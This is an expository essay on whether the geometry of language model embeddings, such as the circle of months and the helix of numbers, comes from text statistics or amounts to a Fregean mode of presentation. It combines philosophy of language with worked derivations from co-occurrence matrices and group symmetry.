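# Is the geometry of language model embeddings a product of text statistics or a way of presenting things?

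## Senses, embeddings and what the deflationary reading claims

A language model represents each word, or fragment of a word, as its own list of numbers. This list, called a vector, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Researchers who plot these points sometimes find regular shapes. For example, the twelve months fall on a circle in calendar order, numbers lie along a helix, and man, woman, king and queen sit near the corners of a parallelogram. These shapes emerge without anyone designing them during training, when an automatic procedure adjusts the model's numbers until it predicts text well.

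Some works, including *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), compare a language model's vectors to what the German logician Gottlob Frege called senses, the ways in which a thing is presented to a thinker. On the opposing view, the deflationary reading, the vectors only reflect the statistics of text or the design of the network, and have no bearing on how anything appears to anyone.

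### Frege's puzzle

For part of its cycle Venus shines after sunset, and for another part it shines before sunrise. Ancient observers had a name for each appearance, the evening star (Hesperus) and the morning star (Phosphorus), and did not at first know that they were watching one planet. Compare two sentences:

- The morning star is the morning star.
- The morning star is the evening star.

Both sentences are true because of the same planet. Yet anyone can accept the first without observing the sky, while the second was a discovery. In his 1892 essay "On Sense and Reference", Frege asked how the two could differ in this way. If a name contributes nothing to a sentence except the thing it stands for, the two sentences contain the same thing in the same places, and a listener should learn the same thing from each.

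Gray, in *Cognitive Significance*, presents the puzzle as a clash between two plausible ideas. The first, Millianism, named after John Stuart Mill, is that the meaning of a proper name is the thing it refers to. The second is that a sentence's meaning determines its significance to a thinker, including how informative it is. Robert Zimmerman is Bob Dylan, so by Millianism "Bob Dylan is Bob Dylan" and "Robert Zimmerman is Bob Dylan" mean the same thing. By the second idea they should then be equally informative, but they plainly aren't. Belief reports make the puzzle harder. Suppose Smith knew Zimmerman as a boy and has heard of the famous Dylan, but doesn't realize they are the same person. Most speakers would agree that Smith believes Dylan is a musician and deny that she believes Zimmerman is one.

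Frege's solution was to give expressions two kinds of significance. An expression's reference, or referent, is the thing it stands for. Its sense, or mode of presentation, is the way it presents that thing to a thinker. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same referent but different senses, which explains why it is informative to learn that the morning star is the evening star. A sense's cognitive significance is the difference it makes to what a thinker can learn, infer or doubt.

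Gray calls that last term an umbrella for several things, including the state of mind a speaker can express with a sentence and the evidence she would count for or against it, and doubts that it has a simple and precise definition. Two names can differ in this respect even for someone who believes they refer to the same person. In one of Gray's cases, Brown already believes that Zimmerman is Dylan. Somebody tells her "Dylan is a Minnesotan. But Dylan is not Zimmerman", and she accepts both sentences. If the first sentence had been "Zimmerman is a Minnesotan", she would have ended up with different beliefs about Zimmerman, even though she took the two names to be interchangeable when she heard it.

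Many philosophers reject Frege's solution. Gray reports that Millianism has been the background to most discussion of the puzzle since the work of Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and others in the 1960s and 1970s. On the newer view, a name typically refers through a chain of uses that leads back to an original baptism, and a speaker doesn't need to have an identifying description in mind. Someone who holds this view may not want to speak of senses at all, in people or in machines. But, as Gray points out, the difference between the two sentences still needs explaining, so the question about vectors remains even if we stop using the word "sense".

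### The test for a difference in sense

The usual test compares whole sentences. According to the lecture notes *Frege's theory of sense*, two sentences differ in cognitive significance, roughly, if and only if a rational agent who understands both could take some attitude toward one and not the other. A Babylonian astronomer could accept "the evening star is bright tonight" and doubt "the morning star is bright tonight". The sentences differ only in two expressions that have the same referent, so the difference in cognitive significance must lie in how the expressions present it.

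Both qualifications matter. Someone who knows no German may wonder whether two German sentences agree in truth value, but her doubt is not evidence about their senses. Speaks gives this example in *Individuating Fregean sense* and adds that a thinker who understands perfectly well may still make a mistake when drunk, tired or distracted.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans gave the test its standard modern form in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), calling it the Intuitive Criterion of Difference. According to Branquinho's *Direct Reference, Cognitive Significance and Fregean Sense* (1992), Evans restricted it to one thinker at one time. The restriction is sensible because a person who believes something on Monday and doubts it on Friday may have changed her mind about a single thought.

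Branquinho also shows that the principle assumes little beyond logic. If two thoughts are the same, whatever is true of one is true of the other, so nobody can believe one without believing the other. Millians can accept this, but they dispute the description of the astronomer. On Nathan Salmon's Millian theory, the astronomer does believe that Hesperus is Phosphorus, because that is the same thing he believes when he accepts "Hesperus is Hesperus". He merely fails to recognise it under another guise. The test therefore cannot settle the dispute without some agreement about what the astronomer believes.

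It is also better at showing difference than sameness. Branquinho's example is a pair of equations, "1038 + 3456 = 4494" and "(1039 − 1) + 3456 = 4494". Anyone who grasps both and accepts one will presumably accept the other. But the thoughts have different structures, and one can reasonably count them as two.

Speaks goes further and argues that the test may be empty as a full account of when senses differ. To test whether a speaker's "Hesperus" sentence and her "Phosphorus" sentence differ in sense, philosophers usually imagine somebody else, perhaps in antiquity, puzzling over the same words. But that person is considering different utterances from hers, so the test needs a relation that determines which of his utterances can stand in for hers. If this relation could link utterances that differ in sense, a single sentence could have two stand-ins that differ in sense from each other. An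 ideal thinker could then be unsure whether the stand-ins agree in truth value, and the test would absurdly imply that the original sentence differs in sense from itself. The relation must therefore guarantee sameness of sense, so applying the test requires already knowing when two utterances share a sense, which is half of what the test was supposed to decide.

The relation can't be sameness of spelling. Speaks borrows a case from Kripke in which Peter hears the name "Paderewski" used once for a pianist and once for a statesman, and does not realise that they are the same man. Peter can doubt "Paderewski is Paderewski", so he seems to have two ways of thinking of the man even though the word is the same.

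Evans's version seems less open to the objection because it compares only sentences that one thinker considers at one time, but Speaks argues that the criterion is empty on every plausible reading. A modest use of the criterion is enough here. If a competent and rational thinker accepts one sentence and doubts another, and the two differ only in co-referring expressions, there is a difference in cognitive significance to explain.

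Even the modest use takes some care with a language model. Something has to stand in for accepting and doubting, presumably the model's answers or the probabilities it assigns to them. And if a model outputs that something is true of Dylan but false of Zimmerman, the cause might be that it represents one man in two ways, or it might be a plain error like that of Speaks's tired thinker.

### Embeddings and the tools for reading them

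A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table to get a vector, called the token's embedding. The embedding does not depend on context, so "bank" has the same embedding in a text about rivers as in a text about loans.

In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, context enters after the embedding. At each token position, the embedding is the starting value of a vector called the residual stream. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) describes this vector as a running sum, typically about 4,000 numbers long, that every layer reads and adds to. Experimenters can inspect the sum after any layer and can also change it.

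The distinction between the embedding table and the residual stream matters for Frege's cases. "The morning star" is several tokens, so no single row of the table stands for the phrase, and any representation the model has of it must form in the residual stream. The table could not reflect Peter's predicament, because it has the same entries for "Paderewski" on both occasions.

Nobody can picture 4,000 dimensions, so researchers reduce the number. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the vectors on two of these directions, called principal components, gives a flat picture of how they vary along those two. The researcher chooses which two to plot, and a shape that is obvious on one pair can be invisible on another.

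A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that an experimenter fits to examples to test whether a property can be read off the vectors. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of number tokens, one probe predicts a number's remainder after division from its embedding; for division by 10, the remainder is the last digit. A successful probe shows only that the embeddings contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can pick up. As Paperno stresses, it does not show that the model uses that information.

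For that, experimenters intervene on the model's internal state. In patching, they run the model on two inputs, such as "two months after January is" and "two months after June is", copy part of the internal state from the January run into the June run, and check whether the answer moves from August toward March. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the state and check whether the output shifts as predicted. A sound experiment repeats the steering with a random direction of the same length, since any large enough change to the state may disrupt the network.

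### A circle, a helix and a parallelogram

The months form the clearest circle. Month number m sits at the angle 360° × m/12, so December is next to January. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this arrangement in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in Mistral 7B, a later open model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then grouped entries that point in similar directions and examined what each group represented, without looking for months in particular. Days of the week also formed a circle in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

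These circles were usually clearest on the second and third principal components. The first component measured something like intensity, which set the radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole figure as a cone. They also argue that the circle is a single feature rather than two separate features plotted together. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift turns it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that never occur at the same time. A ring fits this definition well because a point's position along one axis limits where it can be on the other.

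When numbers lie on a helix, one coordinate grows with the number while two others trace a circle with a fixed period. With a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 sit directly above one another, one full turn apart, and 8 is a tenth of a turn past 7. In a model that arranges numbers this way, a number's position encodes both its rough size and its last digit.

In the parallelogram, the step from "man" to "woman" has nearly the same length and direction as the step from "king" to "queen", so the vector king − man + woman is close to the vector for "queen". The example became famous with word2vec, a 2013 program that learns one vector per word and is much simpler than a transformer.

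In all three figures, different points stand for different things, such as January and February, or 7 and 17. Frege's problem was about one thing presented in two ways, so a circle of months does not yet bear on it. A relevant test would compare "March" with "the third month of the year", or "seventeen" with "the seventh prime".

### What the deflationary reading claims

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that the months form a circle in simple word-embedding models as well as in a large language model. The simple models learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other, so they are unlikely to have a perspective on the calendar. The circle therefore seems to be poor evidence of a perspective in other models, which makes the deflationary reading attractive.

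That line of thought runs together three claims, which need different evidence.

- The claim about origin: the shape comes from the statistics of the training text, or from the design and training of the network.
- The claim about use: the model does not compute with the shape, which is a by-product that an observer can see and the model's own processing ignores.
- The claim about content: the shape does not amount to a sense, or to any part of one.

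The claim about origin can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a clerk in a parcel office has never travelled and has no maps. She pins cards with place names to a wall, placing two cards closer together the more often their names appear on the same shipping docket. Because the dockets go back decades, "Leningrad" ends up among the names of one era and "St Petersburg" among those of another. She uses the wall to route parcels, so if she moves a card, the parcels for that name take a different road. She is confident that parcels for St Petersburg can go by the new line but unsure whether parcels for Leningrad can, and she is surprised to learn from a colleague that they are the same city.

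Every distance on that wall comes from counting, yet the clerk uses the layout, and the two cards correspond to two ways of thinking of one place. The example proves only that the claims are logically separate. A critic may say that the understanding comes entirely from the clerk, who is a person. We would have to study networks to find out whether they have anything that plays her role.

The claim about use can also be false while the claim about content is true. A model might use its circle of months to work out that January comes two months after November, much as a mechanical calendar uses a toothed wheel, and still have nothing that counts as a mode of presentation. Evidence that a model computes with a shape therefore refutes the deflationary reading's claim about use but leaves its claim about content open.

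### Three proposed origins

Researchers have traced the shapes to three kinds of source, and a given shape may owe something to each.

The best developed proposal is based on co-occurrence, which measures how often two words appear near each other compared with what their separate frequencies predict. Karkada and colleagues observed that co-occurrence between the names of two months depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year, and they derived the circle of months from that regularity.

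Token frequency is a cruder statistic, since it ignores each token's neighbours. *Convergent Evolution* examines the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. Listing them in order and breaking the list into repeating waves reveals peaks, called Fourier spikes, at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a transformer and in two networks of other designs. The spikes also appear in a list of how often each number occurs, with no network involved. Round numbers are common in print, which would partly explain the spike at period 10.

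The remaining proposal is that the geometry comes from how the network is built and the task it has to learn. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on small models trained only on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. The models that generalised well arranged their numbers in circles, which could not have come from patterns of neighbouring words in English prose. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports curved and roughly periodic arrangements in the embeddings of a transformer that learned multiplication, although it offers the plots as a visual check and rests its case on other measurements. Engels and colleagues also cite the finding that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark a token's place in the text, which don't represent words, form a helix.

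### What a vector would have to do

Strictly speaking, a vector could not be a Fregean sense. Frege held that complete senses, which he called thoughts, exist independently of any thinker, whereas a vector is a state of a particular machine. The serious proposal is that a vector might do for a model what a mode of presentation does for a person. Frege's own reasons for introducing senses suggest what that job includes:

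1. The vector differs between expressions that have the same referent.
2. The difference affects what the system infers and how it behaves.
3. The vector helps to fix which thing is meant.

The condition on co-referring expressions is easy to meet on its own. Any two strings of letters are likely to get somewhat different vectors, even "sofa" and "couch", which hardly differ in how they present the object. The vectors for "the morning star" and "the evening star" should differ in some respect beyond spelling and register. A good experiment would compare them with the vectors for a pair of near-synonyms, to measure how much vectors differ even when two expressions present a thing in nearly the same way.

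The condition on inference and behaviour concerns cognitive significance. Suppose a text gives the model a new fact about the morning star. If the vectors function as senses, the model should be more likely to draw conclusions about the morning star than about the evening star until it uses the information that they are one planet, and the vectors should cause this difference. A probe cannot establish that causal role, however well it distinguishes the two expressions, so an experimenter would have to alter the vectors and see whether the conclusions change.

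The condition on fixing the referent is harder to interpret, because Frege never explained how a sense determines a referent. Branquinho distinguishes four possibilities. The weakest is that the same sense never goes with two different objects. A stronger one is that the sense contains a description that only the referent satisfies. The third is that the sense is a procedure for identifying the referent. The fourth is that the referent is whatever object the thinker's information comes from, even if some of that information is wrong.

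The choice between these versions changes what a researcher should look for in a network. On the descriptive version, a vector for "the morning star" should encode properties that together single out Venus. On the causal version, the researcher would have to trace the information in the vector back through the training text to people who had watched the sky.

*“Adequate Ideas” and Proper Names* (Sainsbury, 2025) explains Evans's stricter condition: to think about an object, one must know which object it is, which means being able to distinguish it from all other things. This is demanding even for people, who readily talk about historical figures they know by little more than a name. The condition as listed requires only that the vector contribute to settling what is meant, so the rest of the network, the surrounding text and the people who wrote it can also help.

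## How co-occurrence counts produce circles and curves

The case for a statistical origin is clearest in models that learn only from counts of word pairs, such as word2vec. Karkada and colleagues proved that when the counts for a family of words have a certain symmetry, the words' vectors must trace waves, and that the slowest waves form the circle of months. An example with four seasons illustrates most of the proof, which uses some linear algebra.

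### From counts to a matrix

Karkada and colleagues count two words as co-occurring when they stand at most 16 words apart, and they give closer pairs more weight. Let P(i, j) be the probability that a co-occurring pair consists of words i and j, and P(i) the probability of word i on its own. If words fell independently of each other, P(i, j) would equal P(i) × P(j). The ratio

R = P(i, j) / [P(i) × P(j)]

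therefore measures how many times more often than chance the two appear together. Its natural logarithm is the pair's pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is positive for pairs that co-occur more often than chance and negative for pairs that co-occur less often.

PMI is awkward to work with, because two words that never co-occur have an R of 0 and a PMI of minus infinity. A procedure that tries to match such values by minimising squared errors will do badly. Karkada and colleagues instead use a normalized co-occurrence matrix, M*, which has one row and one column for each word:

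M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The top of the fraction is the excess over chance, and the bottom is the average of the observed and expected values. Every entry lies between −2 and 2. Close to chance level the two measures almost coincide, and they separate only for extreme pairs:

| R | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
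| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |

The exact relation is M* = 2 tanh(PMI/2), which follows from a formula in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026). M* always rises with PMI, so the two measures rank word pairs in the same order.

### From the matrix to vectors

Word2vec's training moves the vectors of words that often co-occur closer together and those of unrelated words further apart. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that a common version, skip-gram with negative sampling, implicitly factorizes a matrix of PMI values shifted by a constant. Factorizing a matrix here means finding vectors whose inner products reproduce its entries. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

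Word vectors usually have a few hundred coordinates, far fewer than there are words, so they can only approximate the matrix. In earlier work from 2025, Karkada and a different group of co-authors showed that word2vec then behaves much like a least-squares fit of the inner products to M*. That fit has a known solution, which uses the matrix's eigenvectors.

An eigenvector of M* assigns a number to every word, and multiplying this pattern by M* gives back the same pattern, only larger or smaller. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue, λ. If Φ(i, μ) is the value of pattern number μ at word i, then the word's coordinate number μ is

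W(i, μ) = Φ(i, μ) × √|λ(μ)|

The square root is there because an inner product multiplies two coordinates, and the two roots multiply to λ. When no eigenvalue is negative, adding up all the patterns gives back M*. If the embedding has only 300 coordinates, the best choice is to keep the 300 patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

We can therefore predict the geometry of the months without training a model. If the vectors have enough coordinates, the inner products among the twelve month vectors match the twelve-by-twelve block of M* for the months. The principal components of the months are then the eigenvectors of that block, after we subtract the average month vector.

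### Why a calendar gives waves

In ordinary text "January" and "February" co-occur about as strongly as "November" and "December". Karkada and colleagues idealise this regularity as translation symmetry, meaning that the entry of M* for two months depends only on how many months apart they are. Each month's row is then the previous month's row moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call a matrix with this pattern circulant.

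The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. To see why, write C(a) for the entry that belongs to two months a places apart. Assign the number cos(kx) to month x, where k sets the speed of the wave, and choose k so that a whole number of cycles fits into the year. Multiplying this wave by the matrix gives, at month x, the sum over all a of

C(a) × cos(k(x + a))

By a standard identity, cos(k(x + a)) equals cos(kx)cos(ka) − sin(kx)sin(ka). The months a places ahead and a places behind have the same C but opposite values of sin(ka), so the sine terms cancel. This leaves cos(kx) multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the month:

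λ(k) = sum over a of C(a) × cos(ka)

So the wave keeps its shape, and λ(k) is its eigenvalue. The sum is the discrete Fourier transform of C, which measures how much of each frequency C contains.

The same calculation works for sin(kx) and gives the same eigenvalue. Equal eigenvalues mean equal scaling, so the two waves together place month x at (r cos kx, r sin kx), a point on a circle of radius r. The argument would hold for any items whose similarity depends only on their separation around a loop, and does not depend on what the month names mean.

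### Four seasons by hand

Suppose the block of M* for the four seasons has 1 on the diagonal, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Four seasons allow only four independent patterns. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9. The once-a-year cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because the neighbouring seasons contribute nothing and the opposite season contributes −0.1. The once-a-year sine (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3.

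We turn each pattern into coordinates by scaling it so that the squares of its values add up to 1, then multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue. This gives √0.9/√2, or about 0.67, for the cosine and √0.3/2, or about 0.27, for the alternating pattern.

| | Constant | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Spring | 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
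| Summer | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Autumn | 0.69 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

We can check the result against the original matrix. For winter and spring, the constant coordinates contribute 0.475, the cosine and sine coordinates contribute nothing, and the alternating coordinates contribute −0.075. The total is 0.4, which matches the matrix entry. For winter and summer, the sum is 0.475 − 0.45 + 0.075 = 0.1, which also matches.

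Subtracting the average of the four vectors, called centring, removes the constant column because it is the same for all four seasons. The seasons then lie at the quarter points of a circle of radius 0.67, with winter and summer 0.27 above the circle's plane and spring and autumn 0.27 below it. A smooth curve through the four points would bend like a saddle. Researchers have named the same shape in the months after a Pringles crisp.

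### Circles, arches and ripples

To predict the size of each wave for real words, one needs to know how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits both months and years well. Scale the positions so that the whole range runs from −1 to 1, and let C fall as exp(−distance/σ), where σ sets how far the association reaches. For months they add up the contributions from every way round the loop, since a mention of April may go with the previous January or the next one. When there are many evenly spaced words, the size of wave number n is, apart from a factor common to all the waves,

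a(n) = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k(n)²))

On a calendar, k(n) is πn, so wave n completes n cycles in a year. If σ is 0.5 (three months), the first three waves have sizes of about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.21. When n is large, the size is roughly proportional to 1/n.

The slow waves are the largest, so they make up the first principal components. For the months, the first two components are a cosine and a sine that repeat once a year, and plotting them against each other gives a circle. The third component is a twice-a-year wave, which bends the circle into a saddle. Further components add faster and smaller oscillations, which Karkada and colleagues identify as the "ripples" that other researchers had noticed in three-dimensional plots of language model representations.

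Years don't wrap around, so the waves no longer have to fit a whole number of cycles into the range. The conditions at the two ends determine their speeds instead. For the odd-numbered waves, the speed k must solve tan k = −σk, which gives the first wave between half a cycle and one full cycle over the whole range. Broadly, the first component rises from the earliest years to the latest, while the second has one value in the middle of the range and an opposite one at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form an arch. Other pairs of components give Lissajous curves, the looped figures an oscilloscope shows when one oscillation drives the horizontal axis and another the vertical.

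The waves also explain a finding that seems to conflict with this curvature. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could recover the dates of events, and the latitude and longitude of places, from a language model's internal vectors. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum of coordinates, so it seems unable to turn an arch into a straight line.

A probe can recover dates even when the embeddings don't lie along a straight line. A date rises steadily along the timeline, and Fourier's method approximates a steady rise by adding up sine waves, of which the slow ones contribute most. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for many evenly spaced words on a scale that wraps round, the mean squared error is at most 6/π² of the variance of the positions, divided by the number of sine waves used. The ten slowest waves therefore bring the error down to about 6% of the variance. On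 a two-dimensional map the error falls more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of components. They also fitted probes to the Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, and the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. A successful probe for dates is therefore poor evidence that a model has a separate straight axis for time.

### How closely real text fits

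Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions for word embeddings on the English Wikipedia of November 2023, cleaned down to 2.72 billion words with a vocabulary of 25,000. They estimated σ from the counts and compared the predicted curves with the actual ones. The months formed a circle, although the researchers had to leave "May" out when calculating the components because it is also a verb. The years 1700 to 2020 traced the predicted Lissajous curves, as did the 365 calendar dates when the researchers treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words.

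The curves for years have kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about those wars. Translation symmetry requires 1943 to relate to 1944 just as 1893 relates to 1894, and the many articles about the wars break that symmetry. The kinks are good evidence for the statistical explanation, since there is no obvious reason why a representation of time built on some independent grasp of the calendar would bend there.

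However, Karkada and colleagues computed these word vectors directly as eigenvectors of M*, without running word2vec. The match therefore shows that real co-occurrence counts are symmetrical enough for the formulas to work. The link between M* and trained vectors rests on earlier work about word2vec.

The predictions also usually get the absolute sizes of the waves wrong, though they match the frequencies and relative sizes well. About half the eigenvalues of the Wikipedia matrix are negative, and a single set of vectors cannot reproduce a negative eigenvalue, because no vector has a negative inner product with itself. Word2vec avoids this problem by keeping two vectors for each word, one as a word and one as context. But the geometry of the word vectors alone then follows a version of M* with the negative eigenvalues made positive. The absolute sizes are off because the researchers fitted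 their curve to the ordinary M*.

### Other symmetries, other shapes

Moving every month forward by the same number of places is one kind of symmetry. Storan and colleagues' theorem covers other kinds too, using the mathematical idea of a group. A group is a collection of moves in which doing one move after another always equals a single move in the collection, and every move can be undone by a move in the collection. The twelve shifts of the calendar form a group. Word statistics are invariant under a group if applying any of its moves to both words in a pair leaves the pair's entry in M* unchanged.

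A group can act through matrices, with one matrix for each move, so that doing one move after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Such a system is a representation of the group (in a sense that has nothing to do with representing things in the world). It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller systems. Suppose that exactly one move leads from any word in the family to any other, as with the months. If the statistics are invariant, the theorem implies that the coordinates of each word's vector are entries from the group's irreducible matrices, multiplied by

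√(λ × d / n)

Here n is the number of words, d is the number of rows in the matrix, and λ is an eigenvalue derived from the counts. The group determines which shapes are possible, and the text determines their sizes and which come first.

For the calendar, each irreducible matrix is a single complex number that rotates by a fixed angle each month. Its real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine, so Karkada and colleagues' result is a special case.

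Storan and colleagues tested this case on text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They kept "may" only where the surrounding words suggested a date, which reduced its occurrences from 19,115 to 3,129, close to the counts for other months. The first four components formed two circles, one with a typical step of 31° per month and the other with 66°. Exact symmetry would give 30° and 60°. They rotated each predicted circle to fit the data as closely as possible, then measured the cosine of the angle between each month's predicted and actual vectors, where 1 means the same direction. The mean was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. The shuffled score is above zero because choosing the best rotation raises the score even when the prediction is wrong. When they left the verb "may" in the counts, the score dropped to 0.90.

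A less familiar symmetry comes from music, where there are 24 major and minor triads, three-note chords with one major and one minor for each of the twelve notes of the scale. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones. Inversion mirrors the notes, exchanging major and minor chords. Together they form a group of 24 moves with the same structure as the rotations and reflections of a regular twelve-sided polygon. Swapping the order of a rotation and a reflection generally changes the result.

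To test whether Bach respected this symmetry, Storan and colleagues extracted about 24,000 chords from his 371 chorales and built M* from chords that occurred within three places of each other. They then replaced each set of entries that the symmetry would make equal with the average of that set. The simplified matrix had 19 free numbers instead of 300, but it accounted for 82% of the variation in the original (R² = 0.822). None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords did as well. Transposition alone, which leaves 26 free numbers, accounted for 83%, so adding the mirror symmetry barely reduced the fit.

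The theory predicts that major chords and minor chords lie on two interleaved circles of equal size. In the strongest plane of the Bach vectors, one semitone corresponds to a turn of 150°. A fifth is seven semitones, which makes 1,050°, or 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore next to each other, forming the circle of fifths. The mean cosine between predicted and actual chord vectors was 0.98 in this plane, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels. In the next two planes, the mean cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 and 0.80.

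These high scores should be read with care because the predicted and actual vectors come from the same matrix. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry is guaranteed once the counts are invariant, so the cosines mainly measure how close the counts are to invariant. A better test predicted the vectors of half the chorales from the other half. The symmetrical matrix reached a cosine of 0.89 with only twelve chorales, while the raw counts needed around fifty to do equally well. The symmetry is therefore a regularity of Bach's harmony that carries over to pieces outside the sample.

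### Waves that come from the method

A sceptic could object that the waves come more from principal component analysis than from words. Suppose a thousand quantities drift at random, each keeping most of its previous value at every step and adding some noise. None of them has a cycle, but the similarity between two moments falls exponentially with the time between them, which is the same assumption that Karkada and colleagues make about years. If we treat each moment as a vector of a thousand readings and compute the principal components, the same mathematics gives the same sine waves.

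Statisticians have long known about this effect. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) studies it in the roll-call votes of the 2005 United States House of Representatives. Multidimensional scaling places items on a map so that the distances between them match their dissimilarities as closely as possible. Certain versions of it produced a horseshoe when applied to the legislators' voting records. The paper mentions hundreds of examples in real applications. The usual textbook explanation is that horseshoes appear when the items have an order but only the distances between near neighbours can be estimated accurately. The paper shows mathematically that an exponential curve, which gives little weight to differences among distant items, has the same effect.

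Neuroscientists have run into the problem in recordings of brain activity. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss a paper by Shinn on the subject and warn that simple, intuitive patterns in such a plot can mislead. The directions of greatest variance need not correspond to separate processes in whatever produced the data.

The objection is right about the arch of years. Its bend shows that nearby years have similar vectors and that similarity fades with distance, but many things that change gradually would produce the same bend. A sine wave in a plot does not show that a model contains an oscillating process, or that a particular component has a separate function. The choice of axes is also partly arbitrary, since the cosine and sine of a circle have equal eigenvalues and any rotation of the two describes the data equally well.

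The objection is weaker for the circle of months. If we keep all the components, principal component analysis just rotates the centred vectors and preserves the distances between them, so December is close to January only if their vectors really are close. A two-dimensional plot can still mislead, because the ends of a horseshoe may curl towards each other. It is safer to check from the inner products whether December and January are about as similar as June and July. Karkada and colleagues show the full table of inner products alongside their plots, and for the months it has this wrap-around pattern. Smoothness would explain why the months lie on a curve, but for the curve to close into a loop, the year must also repeat in the text.

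The artifact supports the deflationary idea that producing a wave takes no special understanding, but it also makes the wave weak evidence of what the model does. The distances between the vectors are the part of the geometry that later processing could use.

### From word embeddings to language models

The proofs concern only word embedding models. A transformer learns to predict the next token from everything before it, and there is no proof that its residual stream must factorize M*, so whether the explanation extends to language models is an empirical question.

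Karkada and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. They gave it short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the final token. The months formed a circle and the years formed an open curve, both similar to the predicted shapes. For places, they used the 48 contiguous American states and also tested EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole passages of text into vectors. In both models the main components varied slowly across the map, as they would if the co-occurrence of two states depended only on the distance between them. Because the states are unevenly spaced, the wave formulas don't strictly apply, so the researchers computed the prediction numerically, using two settings they chose by eye.

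The agreement is judged mostly by comparing plots. Gemma 2's vectors also reflect how the model splits text into tokens, which has nothing to do with time or geography. Years are split into single digits, which makes the vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 unusually similar. For the states, the researchers left out the strongest component of the vectors because it separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest.

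Storan and colleagues compare the predicted geometry with measurements from ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. In its third layer, the triads form the same two circles, with a mean cosine of 0.91 between prediction and measurement, against 0.29 for shuffled labels. But they chose that layer because it showed the pattern strongly, and they estimated the sizes in the prediction from the model's own vectors instead of from chord counts. The result therefore shows that the transformer's vectors have the symmetry, but not that chord counts produced it.

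There are reasons to expect the findings on word embeddings to carry over partly to language models. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, so later learning may build on geometry already learned from pair counts. But two systems can learn the same circle in different ways, as the small networks trained on modular arithmetic show. A more direct test would be to change the month statistics in a training corpus, train a language model on it from scratch and check whether the circle changes as predicted. Karkada and colleagues altered the counts only for word embeddings, and found the circle surprisingly hard to remove.

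The word "May" is the clearest example of the limits of what pair counts can explain. In a word embedding, a single vector represents both the month and the verb, and it sits away from the circle of months. When Gemma 2 receives the word alone, this distortion persists through all the layers. When the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, its representation moves towards its place on the circle over successive layers. Karkada and colleagues leave explaining this movement to future work.

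## What the statistics depend on: deleted month pairs, seasonal words and the night sky

The derivation of the circle starts from how often the names of two months occur near each other. When Karkada and colleagues deleted those counts, the months still formed a circle. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the time of year, which also help determine where the months sit.

### Deleting the month pairs

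The researchers started with the matrix M* for 25,000 words of Wikipedia. For every pair of months, they replaced the observed co-occurrence with the value expected by chance. This set all 144 month-to-month entries to zero, so those entries no longer showed that January is closer to February than to July. They then computed vectors with 1,000 coordinates in the usual way.

The months still formed a circle in calendar order, with "May" again left out when calculating the components. The inner products among the month vectors were also close to the original entries, so the procedure roughly restored the numbers the researchers had removed.

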